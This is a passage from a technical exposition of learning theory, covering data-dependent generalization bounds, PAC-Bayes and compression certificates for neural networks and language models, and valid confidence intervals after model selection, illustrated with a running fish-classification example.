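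They also prove an *oracle inequality*, the counterpart of the oracle bound for SRM. The oracle here knows both the lowest true error in each class and how much overfitting to expect there, and the learner does nearly as well without this knowledge. If $\hat h$ is the returned model and $h_n^*$ the best model in class $n$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_D(\hat h)\;\le\;\min_n\Big\{L_D(h_n^*)+\mathbb{E}R_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}\Big\}+\frac{2.77}{\sqrt m}.$$

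The right-hand side depends on the unknown distribution, so the team cannot compute it or use it in place of the certificate. The inequality does show that the team loses little by not knowing the class. With 10,000 photos, the extra terms for class 50 are 5.9 and 2.8 points. Koltchinskii proves a similar inequality with other constants, and also proves that the average penalty is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d_n/m}$. SRM's nonuniform learning guarantee therefore still holds, and the bound can be much better when the distribution is favorable.

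The team must still fix the list of classes and its order before seeing the data. The term with $\ln n$ comes from giving class $n$ a share of the failure probability proportional to $1/n^2$, so it is a prior weight in another form.

The penalty is also hard to compute, since finding the best fit to random labels is often as hard as training. Bartlett and colleagues propose a penalty that takes less computation because it needs only one extra fit. They flip the labels of half the sample, train on the result, and set the penalty to 1 minus twice the error. If the error on the half-flipped data is 40%, the penalty is 20 percentage points. Either penalty comes out too small if the search misses the best fit. Bartlett and colleagues say the theorem still applies if the same algorithm is used for training and for computing the penalty, and it minimizes the error over some smaller class both times.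 But Koltchinskii notes that in many cases nobody knows how close an approximate search comes to the best fit.

### Orders measured on the sample

Some natural orders depend on the data. Suppose the software describes each photo by 1,000 measurements instead of two, and a classifier is a flat cut through this space. Flat cuts have VC dimension 1,001, which is large for 10,000 photos. But some cuts may pass through a wide empty strip between the seabass and everything else, and it seems reasonable to trust those more. Researchers call the distance from a cut to the nearest photo its margin, but we call it the *clearance* to avoid confusion with the margin of a bound. The team cannot sort cuts by clearance before seeing the photos.

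Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) showed that an error bound can still hold when the hierarchy of classes is chosen in response to the data. They applied this result to the margin, the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest training points. Support vector machines maximize this distance, so the result helps to explain why they generalize well. The paper also gives a more general result for *luckiness* functions, which measure how favorable a sample is for a given model. One of its four examples is the VC dimension measured on the sample itself.

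A score works only if it satisfies "probable smoothness", which Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, describe as a limit on how many models are as lucky as a given one on a double sample. In the proof with two samples of $m$ photos, a model that looks lucky on the first must, with high probability, label all $2m$ photos in one of a small number of ways. The union bound then has to cover only those labellings. Clearance meets the condition because few labellings leave a wide empty strip, whatever the number of measurements. Training error does not meet it in a rich class, because the models that are perfect on the first sample may label the second in all $2^m$ ways.

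A version of the bound for clearance, which Bartlett and colleagues use as a penalty, allows some exceptions. If all but $K$ of the photos are on the correct side with clearance at least $\gamma$, and all of them lie within distance $R$ of the origin, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error is at most

$$\frac{K}{m}+27.18\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}\big(\log^2m+84\big)+\log\frac4\delta\Big)}.$$

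The number of measurements does not appear in the formula, but the constants are large. Even with $\gamma=R$, it takes tens of millions of photos to bring the second term down to 10 points. The formula explains why clearance helps, but it wouldn't give the seabass team a usable certificate.

A luckiness bound also gives its guarantee only after the data have been sampled. The team cannot be sure beforehand that the photos will leave a wide strip, so it cannot use the bound to work out how many photos to label. According to Pour and Ben-David, the general framework is also limited to cases where some model fits the data perfectly, although the bound for clearance tolerates $K$ exceptions.

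By the same reasoning, the sample can determine the class itself. Suppose the team considers only spheres centred on one photo in its sample and passing through another. The class of all spheres in 1,000 dimensions has VC dimension 1,001. But a double sample of 20,000 photos gives at most 400 million spheres of the restricted kind, and these include every sphere the team could have considered, however the coin flips divide the photos. The logarithm of 400 million is about 20. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extends VC theory to such classes and to hierarchies of them. *Algorithmic Luckiness* narrows the count further, to the models that one fixed learning algorithm could have returned.

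Koltchinskii comes closest to a class that grows during learning. The learner starts from a single model, and an extension rule lists finitely many models to try next. The learner drops the clearly bad ones, extends the rest, and repeats. In one example, the rule adds a dimension whenever the search gets stuck, as when someone enlarges a neural network during training.

The resulting pool of models depends on the sample, but with high probability it lies between two fixed but unknown pools that depend only on the true distribution. The learner can compute a Rademacher penalty on a slightly enlarged version of its own pool and use it to decide when to stop. The extension rule has to be fixed in advance. If the team rewrites it because the search went badly, the outer pool no longer covers everything the team might have tried.

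### Counting the classes that a sample can tell apart

Pour and Ben-David use no prior weights. They start from a collection of classes, which may be uncountable, and ask how many of them can be distinguished on a sample. Two classes are equivalent on a set of points if they produce the same set of labellings of those points. The *growth parameter* $\tau(m)$ is the largest number of pairwise non-equivalent classes in the collection on any set of $m$ points.

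$\tau(m)$ is 1 if the collection has only one class, and the number of labellings the models produce if every model is its own class. The useful cases lie in between. Suppose the team thinks similar photos usually show the same thing, but doesn't know how similar they have to be. For every distance $r$, let $H_r$ contain the models that never give different labels to two photos closer than $r$. (These models may leave some photos unlabelled, which counts as a mistake.) There are uncountably many values of $r$, but two of them allow different labellings of a sample only if the distance between some pair of its photos falls between them. So $\tau(m)$ is at most about $m^2/2$. For 20,000 photos that is 200 million, whose logarithm is about 19. An SRM learner would have to list some values of $r$ beforehand, and the best one might lie between two of them.

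Write $L_D(H)$ for the lowest true error in class $H$ and $d_H$ for its VC dimension. Their main theorem states that there is a learner whose returned model $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every distribution,

$$L_D(\hat h)\;\le\;\min_{H}\left\{L_D(H)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\big(d_H+\log\tau(2m)\big)\log^2m+\log\frac1\delta}{m}}\right)\right\}.$$

This bound has $\log\tau(2m)$ where the bound for SRM has $\ln(1/w(n))$. Since $\log\tau(2m)$ is the same for every class, the bound for a good model is no looser if the team thought its class unlikely.

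The learner works as follows:

1. It goes through all short and long selections of photos from its sample.
2. On each selection it trains one predictor for every class. The predictor is a majority vote of roughly $\log m$ simpler ones, which use only the labellings that the class produces on their training photos and the new photo. Equivalent classes therefore give the same predictions.
3. It assesses each predictor on the photos left out, adds a penalty that grows with the size of the selection, and returns the predictor with the lowest total.

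If the positions of the selected photos were fixed in advance, say as the 3rd, the 17th and the 58th, the remaining photos would be a proper holdout, with at most $\tau(m)$ different sets of predictions to compare on it. A union bound over all the positions the learner might have selected extends this argument to positions chosen from the data, and adds $k\log m$ to the penalty for selections of $k$ photos. A class that is easy to learn on these data needs only a small selection, about three times its VC dimension for each voter, and so gets a small penalty. The size of the selection thus replaces the prior weight. One factor of $\log m$ comes from the number of voters and the other from the union bound over positions.

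Pour and Ben-David also construct a collection on which SRM fails. Class $n$ can label a block of $n$ points in every way and labels everything else 1. It also has one special model, which labels half of a second block 0 and everything else 1. Suppose the data come only from the second block of a class far down the list, and that class's special model labels them correctly. Every other model in the collection is then wrong on half the points. If the class is late enough, its penalty exceeds the 50% training error of the other models, and SRM returns one of those instead. For every sample size, SRM has an error of 1/2 on some distribution of this kind with probability at least $1-\delta$. The new learner's error on these distributions is at most of order $\sqrt{(\log^2m+\log(1/\delta))/m}$, which tends to zero. This bound follows from a sharper form of the theorem, which uses the capacity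 and the number of distinguishable classes on typical samples, and here that number is two.

The distribution in this example changes with the sample size, and on any one of these distributions SRM would eventually find the special model. With 10,000 photos, 95% confidence, weights of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ and a constant of 1 in the penalty, SRM with ordinary VC dimensions fails if the special model is in about class 2,700 or later. If SRM instead measures capacity on the sample, only the weight penalizes the special model, and the first class where SRM fails has a number with more than 500 digits. Most of the practical advantage in this example therefore comes from measuring capacity on the data, which Rademacher penalties also do. The stronger case for the new method is a collection like the one indexed by $r$, which no list can cover completely.

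At 10,000 photos, the theorem's $\log^2m$ factor is about 85, which makes the capacity part of the margin about nine times wider, not counting a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The search is also infeasible, since there are $10^{80}$ ways to pick even 20 photos in order from 10,000 when repeats are allowed. The theorem shows what is possible with a given amount of data, but it doesn't provide a method the team could run.

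This does not get around the fundamental theorem either. If the models label every point, the whole collection produces at most $\tau(m)$ times as many labellings as the class that produces the most. So if $\tau(m)$ grows only polynomially and every class has VC dimension at most some fixed $d$, the union has finite VC dimension and was already learnable. Otherwise the sample size still depends on the capacity of the competitor's class, so the guarantee remains nonuniform.

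The team must also fix the collection before seeing the photos. A collection containing only the winner of the million guessing models would have $\tau(m)=1$ and VC dimension 0, but its bound would be as invalid as the one with the weight of 1. Even when the team fixes the collection in advance, it still has to group the models so that a good one is in a class of low capacity, so Norton's objection to SRM applies to the grouping.

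## Priors, description length and large neural networks

The bounds described so far give a narrow margin only if a good model lies in a class of low capacity. Large neural networks seem not to meet this condition. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training sets the numerical weights on the connections between them. These weights, or parameters, often far outnumber the training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the capacity bound *vacuous*, meaning that it allows an error of 100%. Yet on a two-class version of the same task, the error of much larger networks,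 estimated from held-out images, is no more than about 3%.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured how much large neural networks can fit. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 photos of ten kinds of object, with a random one. Then they trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives the results without regularization (measures that discourage overfitting).

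| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Rademacher penalties essentially measure how well a class can fit random labels, so a class that fits them this well has a penalty close to 1.

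The Inception network in the first row had no training errors with either set of labels, but its true error was about 14% with the true labels and 90% with the random ones. A bound that depends only on the class, the algorithm and the training error must hold in both cases, so it cannot be lower than 90%. Regularization doesn't explain the difference, since random cropping and a penalty on large weights together raised the accuracy on true labels only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

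Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the experiment rules out bounds based on the capacity of the whole class, but not bounds that weight the models in advance. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of the coefficient. It fits simple data with a smooth curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. The description-length bound from structural risk minimization is looser for the fit to noise, because that fit takes far more bits to describe. This reply helps with neural networks only if the networks people train in practice have short descriptions.

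### A limit on uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to replace the parameter count in generalization bounds with properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these bounds change with the number of examples $m$. In networks trained on MNIST one image at a time, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds would rise by a factor of almost 5. The bounds depended more favorably on $m$ when training used larger batches of images.

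Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case where uniform convergence provably fails. Each example has a few coordinates that carry the signal and many more than $m$ that contain only random noise. A linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, gives the classifier good weights on the signal coordinates and stores in the remaining weights the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

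The stored noise has almost no effect on a new example, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The signal contributes 4 towards the correct label, so the true error is close to zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a sample exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. On this altered sample, the stored noise contributes about 32 towards the wrong label on every example, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

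A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. Each model has its own bad sample, and together there are too many of these to exclude. The uniform margin is therefore nearly 100 percentage points, even for a class that contains only the models that training returns, all of which have tiny true errors. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units and extended the argument to the PAC-Bayes bounds described below. They do not rule out bounds for training with explicit regularization.

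Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model $\hat h$ with a surrogate $g$ that fits the training data less closely:

$$L_D(\hat h)-L_S(\hat h)=\big[L_D(\hat h)-L_D(g)\big]+\big[L_D(g)-L_S(g)\big]+\big[L_S(g)-L_S(\hat h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence bounds the middle term, but the other two need separate arguments. In linear regression with more features than examples, for instance, $g$ can be the model that the same method would have found if the labels had no noise. Even under this reply, uniform convergence over the trained models alone is not enough.

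### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a distribution $P$ over models, called the *prior*. After training, it may choose any other distribution $Q$, called the *posterior*. To label a photo, it draws a model from $Q$ and uses that model's answer. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) uses a common form of the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

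$$L_D(Q)\;\le\;L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Here $L_D(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ are the average true error and the average training error of models drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models $h$ drawn from $Q$. It measures how far the posterior $Q$ is from the prior $P$, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and is zero if $Q = P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is the penalty that SRM applies to a list of single models.

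The proof has three steps. Let $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ be the divergence between two coins that come up "wrong" with probabilities $q$ and $p$.

1. For any one model $h$, the average of $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(L_S(h),L_D(h))}$ over all samples is at most $2\sqrt m$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit applies when we also average over models drawn from $P$. So, except with probability $\delta$, the average over $P$ on the team's own sample is at most $2\sqrt m/\delta$.
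2. For any function $f$ and any $Q$, the average of $f$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $P$. We apply this with $f=m\,\mathrm{kl}(L_S(h),L_D(h))$.
3. The inequality $2(p-q)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ turns the result into a bound on the gap between the two errors.

Suppose the team has 60,000 labelled photos, a divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$. The logarithm in the bound is about 9.2, so the margin is $\sqrt{5009.2/120{,}000}$, or about 20.4 percentage points. With a divergence of zero, it would be 0.9 points.

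The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If $P$ and $Q$ are both normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. A distance of $100\sigma$ gives a divergence of 5,000 nats. In a network with a million weights, that distance is a typical change of only $0.1\sigma$ per weight. The bound is therefore useful when training ends in a wide region where adding a lot of noise to the weights causes few training errors.

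If the learner picks one of 1,000 architectures (ways of arranging the units and connections) that the team listed in advance, the team can give each architecture its own prior and use the average of the 1,000 as the overall prior. This adds at most $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats, to the divergence, and the margin grows by less than 0.02 points, however the learner searches the list. Even if the learner can use any architecture that takes 1,000 bits to describe in a language fixed beforehand, the choice adds 693 nats to the divergence and the margin is 21.8 points. The same calculation can cover the record of an entire search.

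Choosing an architecture therefore adds little to the bound's complexity term, which comes almost entirely from the information in the weights. The 5,000 nats in the example amount to about 900 bytes, while a million weights stored at 32 bits each take 4 million bytes. With 60,000 photos, the bound becomes vacuous at about 120,000 nats, or 22 kilobytes, even with no training errors.

This also explains how a bound can differ between true and random labels for the same class. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses a prior over the functions that a network computes, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data perfectly, so its divergence from the prior is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the prior probability of a perfect fit.

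If the labels are 60,000 coin flips, $p$ is $2^{-60{,}000}$ on average. The divergence is then at least 41,600 nats on average, which gives a margin of about 59 points, enough to cover the true error of 50%. For real labels $p$ can be much larger. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested 19 architectures on five image datasets and found that their bound tracked changes in error across datasets, architectures and training-set sizes. The bound does not capture the effect of the training algorithm, and they describe their results on rigour and efficient computation as promising but not conclusive.

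### Where the prior may come from

The team would like the prior to be close to the trained network, because the divergence measures the distance between them, but the first step of the proof requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. Setting $P=Q$ after training violates this requirement. It reduces the divergence to zero and the margin to 0.9 points, so a network that has memorized 60,000 random labels would get a certificate of 0.9% despite a true error of 50%. Tuning only the centre or width of the prior on the same data is a milder version of this mistake.

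One valid way to get a better prior is to let the data choose its width from a list fixed in advance. Dziugaite and Roy do this, giving the $j$-th width a weight of $6/(\pi^2j^2)$, so choosing the hundredth width adds a penalty of 9.7 nats.

The team can also split its data. It trains a first network on 30,000 photos, centres the prior on it, and computes the bound on the other 30,000. If this reduces the divergence from 5,000 nats to 500, the margin falls from 20.4 points to 9.2, even though the bound now uses only half the photos. The split lowers the margin if it cuts the divergence by slightly more than half. Final training may still use all the photos, because the posterior may depend on all the data. The prior may also depend on the photos used in the bound if a differentially private algorithm produces it, but the bound then needs an extra term. Such an algorithm limits the influence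 of any one photo on the prior.

Language models usually come with a prior of this kind because developers train them in stages. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a later stage, in which a model is trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Its bounds take the pretrained model as the starting point and count only the description length of the change in the weights. This is valid if the training tasks are independent of the pretraining data, which may not hold if the tasks or their answers were already on the web.

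A good prior matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers learners that keep the model's weights fixed and search for a good prompt, the text that instructs the model. If all prompts of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely under the prior, each has a description length of 541 nats. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 52 points. Under a prior that favours natural sentences, the same prompt might have a description length of only 100 nats, which would reduce the margin to 23 points.

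### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They started from an ordinary trained network and adjusted the centre and width of the noise on each weight to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. On the two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%.

Later researchers often used the description-length bound instead, treating a model's compressed file as its description. Wilson describes the procedure as training the network by any method, measuring its training error and file size, and putting both into the bound.

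Text makes this harder because neighbouring tokens are not independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach that counted each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance.

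Finzi and colleagues treat every token as a data point and allow each one to depend on the text before it. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each and trains on $D$ tokens with a vocabulary of size $V$, the gap between expected and training loss is at most about

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{(loss from rounding the weights)},\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

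where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They consider a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and 3 bits per weight. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of about 11. In experiments with 4 bits per weight on the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as the models grew.

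The next large improvement came from a better way of describing models. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student model generates candidate texts for its own training. At each step, a teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one candidate so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. Anyone who has the untrained student, the training rule, the random seed and the list of picks can repeat the training and recover the trained student exactly. The description therefore consists only of the picks, which take few bits when teacher and student nearly agree.

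For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the description length is about 1 bit per parameter. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, going from 4 bits to 1 reduces the sum of the $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ terms from about 2.0 nats per token to 0.6. For these models, the bounds of Qiu and colleagues are better than those from an idealized 4-bit method that loses no accuracy, and they tighten as the models grow. Larger models also need fewer bits to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, though the training loss kept falling.

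Sending a model this way would take far too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. This does not affect the certificate, which requires only that the code exists and that its length is known.

The choice of inequality also affects how tight the guarantee is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. Its tightest certificates come from a bound with a constant that the user can optimize after seeing the data, with no extra penalty and no held-out data.

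### Certificates for the network in use

Most of these certificates apply to a changed version of the network. Dziugaite and Roy's certificate covers a network that adds fresh random noise to its weights each time it labels an image. The certificate of Finzi and colleagues covers a model with rounded weights and slightly smoothed predictions. It bounds only the expected loss on new next tokens drawn for contexts in the training text, which is a weaker guarantee than one for new documents. Qiu and colleagues certify the student, not the teacher that trained on the real data.

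*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) describes two ways to certify the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) divides the data in a way fixed beforehand, without compressing the network or adding noise. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) certifies a simpler surrogate, then uses unlabelled data to measure how often the two models disagree. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. If the surrogate's error is certified to be at most 10% and the models disagree on 3% of 10,000 fresh unlabelled photos, the original's error is at most about 14%, allowing for sampling error. This step requires no further labels, but the fresh photos must not have been used to choose either model.

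A labelled holdout gives a tighter certificate (3% on MNIST, compared with Dziugaite and Roy's 16–22%) and applies to the network without modification. But unlike the simple holdout bound, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so the learner can reuse the training data any number of times as long as the prior stays fixed.

### Implicit bias and worst-case capacity

Many researchers think that worst-case capacity is the wrong measure for neural networks because it counts models that training would never return on real data. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm ends up at one of them. Its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others, which nobody designed, is called its *implicit bias*. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent finds the perfect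 fit with the smallest weights. If gradient descent similarly tends to find smooth or simple functions in neural networks, it might memorize noise only when there is no simpler fit.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this account assumes what it needs to explain. The classical theorems connect low capacity of a *class* to a small gap between training error and true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, and that simplicity depends on the language or parametrization used to describe the model. In their view, compression bounds don't provide one, because these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. A further difficulty is that in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, uniform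 convergence fails even for the class of models that the algorithm returns.

The objection is strong against treating implicit bias as a complete explanation, but it does not weaken the certificates. A team can compute a compression bound without assuming that its network will be compressible, because it measures the description length after training. If the description is long, the bound is loose but still valid.

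Worst-case capacity also remains the right measure for a learning guarantee, because by the fundamental theorem such a guarantee depends on the VC dimension, regardless of which hypotheses the training algorithm tends to choose. It is far too pessimistic only for judging one trained network on one real dataset.

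## Confidence intervals after a model has been selected

The certificates described so far bound how often a model's predictions are wrong. Statisticians often want to know the size of an effect instead, and they first encountered the problem of selection in that setting. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace the concern to 1949, when Koopmans noted that researchers constantly use hints from their data to choose which hypotheses to test on that same data.

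Suppose the seabass team has daily fish counts and records 20 variables, such as water temperature and tide, to learn which conditions in the strait affect the count. A *linear regression* predicts the count from a weighted sum of the variables, and each variable's weight is its *coefficient*. The team keeps the variables that seem to affect the count, then uses the same data to compute 95% confidence intervals for their coefficients. *Post-selection inference* is the study of how to make such intervals valid.

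### Why the nominal 95% fails

In the simplest case, the 20 estimates are independent, and each is normally distributed around its true coefficient with a standard error of 1. The textbook interval extends 1.96 to either side of the estimate. For a variable the team picked in advance, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true coefficient.

Now suppose that none of the variables has any effect, and that the team reports only the estimate furthest from zero. The interval around that estimate contains the true value, zero, only if all 20 estimates lie within 1.96 of zero, which has probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In the other 64% of samples, the team reports an effect that doesn't exist.

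Selection reduces the coverage of confidence intervals less when the effects are strong, because the procedure then selects the same variable in almost every sample. Neufeld and colleagues simulated textbook 90% intervals for the largest of several estimates. The intervals contained the true value in under 1% of datasets when there was no signal, in 78% when the signal was medium, and in 89% when it was strong.

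### Covering every model that could have been selected

Selecting a model's variables also affects what its coefficients mean. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of predicting who buys a high-tech gadget. Younger people may be less likely than older people to buy it overall, but more likely than older people with the same income. The coefficient of age then changes sign when income is added to the model. Both values are correct, because the first compares people across all incomes and the second compares people with the same income.

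Each of the team's 20 variables appears in $2^{19}$ possible models, which makes about 10.5 million coefficients in total. All of them are fixed numbers, and only the choice among them is random. Berk and colleagues therefore ask for intervals that cover all of them at once. They measure how far each estimate lies from its own true value, in standard errors, and find the smallest $K$ such that

$$P\Big(\max_{\text{models } M}\;\max_{j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}|\le K\Big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

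where $t_{j\cdot M}$ is that distance for variable $j$ in model $M$. Intervals of $K$ standard errors on either side are then valid after any selection, because the largest distance within the chosen model cannot exceed the largest distance overall. Uniform convergence works in the same way.

If the variables are uncorrelated, each variable's coefficient is the same in every model, so there are only 20 different coefficients and $K$ is about 3.02 instead of 1.96. Correlation can make $K$ much larger. With $p$ variables, $K$ grows at a rate between $\sqrt{\ln p}$ and $\sqrt p$, and *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) puts the upper rate at $0.866\sqrt p$. For 1,000 variables that is about 27, compared with 4.05 if they are uncorrelated. $K$ is smaller if the team commits beforehand to models with few variables.

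This method needs the list of possible models but not the selection rule, so analysts may compare several selection methods, look at plots and change their minds. The selected model doesn't have to be correct either, though the method assumes normal errors with equal variance and an independent estimate of that variance.

The drawback is that these intervals are wide. The full $K$ is necessary for someone who searches every model for the most significant coefficient, but most selection rules need a smaller constant. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) derives a constant for one known rule, and it shrinks as the rule's choice depends less on the particular sample. But all these intervals are still centred on an estimate that selection has biased. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated choosing the largest estimate after adding random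 noise. Even the narrowest symmetric interval with the right coverage, which nobody could compute in practice, was wider on average than an interval that also corrected for the bias.

### Correcting for the selection that took place

Conditional inference makes that correction by using the distribution of the estimate over only the samples that lead to the same selection. Suppose temperature is selected because its estimate, 2.5, is the furthest from zero, and the runner-up's estimate is 2.0 from zero. Given the runner-up's size and the positive sign of temperature's estimate, temperature could have been selected only with an estimate above 2.0. We therefore compare 2.5 with a normal distribution truncated to values above 2.0. The confidence interval contains the values of the true coefficient for which 2.5 would not be unusual under this truncated distribution.

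| Winning estimate | Runner-up | Textbook interval | Simultaneous interval | Conditional interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 to 5.5 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |

The correction has almost no effect when the selected model beat the others by a wide margin, but it is severe when the margin was narrow, because the selection used most of the information in the estimate. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that conditional intervals can have infinite expected width.

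Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, extended the idea to a widely used selection method. The lasso fits a regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so drops those variables. The correction takes three steps:

1. Describe the selection. The datasets for which the lasso keeps a given set of variables, with given signs, are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They form a region with flat sides.
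2. Find the limits for one coefficient. Its estimate is a weighted sum of the daily counts. With the rest of the data held fixed, the estimate can move only until it reaches a side of the region, where the selection would change.
3. Compute the interval from a normal distribution truncated at those limits, as in the table.

The resulting intervals have 95% coverage *among the samples that select this model*, which simultaneous intervals do not guarantee. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one large effect and many zero effects, using simultaneous 90% intervals. Coverage was 98% overall, but only 81% when the selected variable had no effect. They argue that an analyst who selects the wrong variable is then also more likely to report an interval that misses the true effect, and that conditional coverage should be the goal. They concede that requiring conditional coverage can leave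 almost no power to detect anything.

Conditional inference requires knowing the exact selection rule. According to *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026), each rule typically needs a new, complicated derivation, and existing methods mostly apply to normally distributed data.

### Splitting the data

The team can avoid all of this by selecting variables on half of the days and computing textbook intervals on the other half. If the days are independent, the intervals are valid however the team searched the first half, even if nobody kept a record. They are about 41% wider than textbook intervals on the full data, because half the data gives a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large. In the example they extend 2.77 to either side, compared with 3.02 for the simultaneous intervals. But the team also selects variables with only half the data, so it is more likely to pick the wrong ones.

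Data splitting discards any information left in the first half after selection. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), Fithian, Sun and Taylor recover this information by *data carving*. They select a model using one part of the data, then compute the interval from all of it, conditional on the selection. Carving is more powerful than splitting, but it again requires knowing the selection rule. A related method adds a little random noise to the data before selection, which leaves some information for the interval even when the selected model scored only slightly better than another.

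### What Leeb and Pötscher ruled out

In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved that no method can reliably estimate from the data how far selection distorts an estimate and correct for that distortion.

Suppose the team wants to estimate the effect of temperature and isn't sure whether to include the tide in the model. It tests the tide's coefficient, drops the tide if the result is not significant, and then estimates the effect of temperature. Given which model the test selected, the error of this estimate has a distribution that may not be centered at zero. For any fixed true coefficients, the team can estimate that distribution accurately with enough data, but no single sample size is enough for all possible true coefficients.

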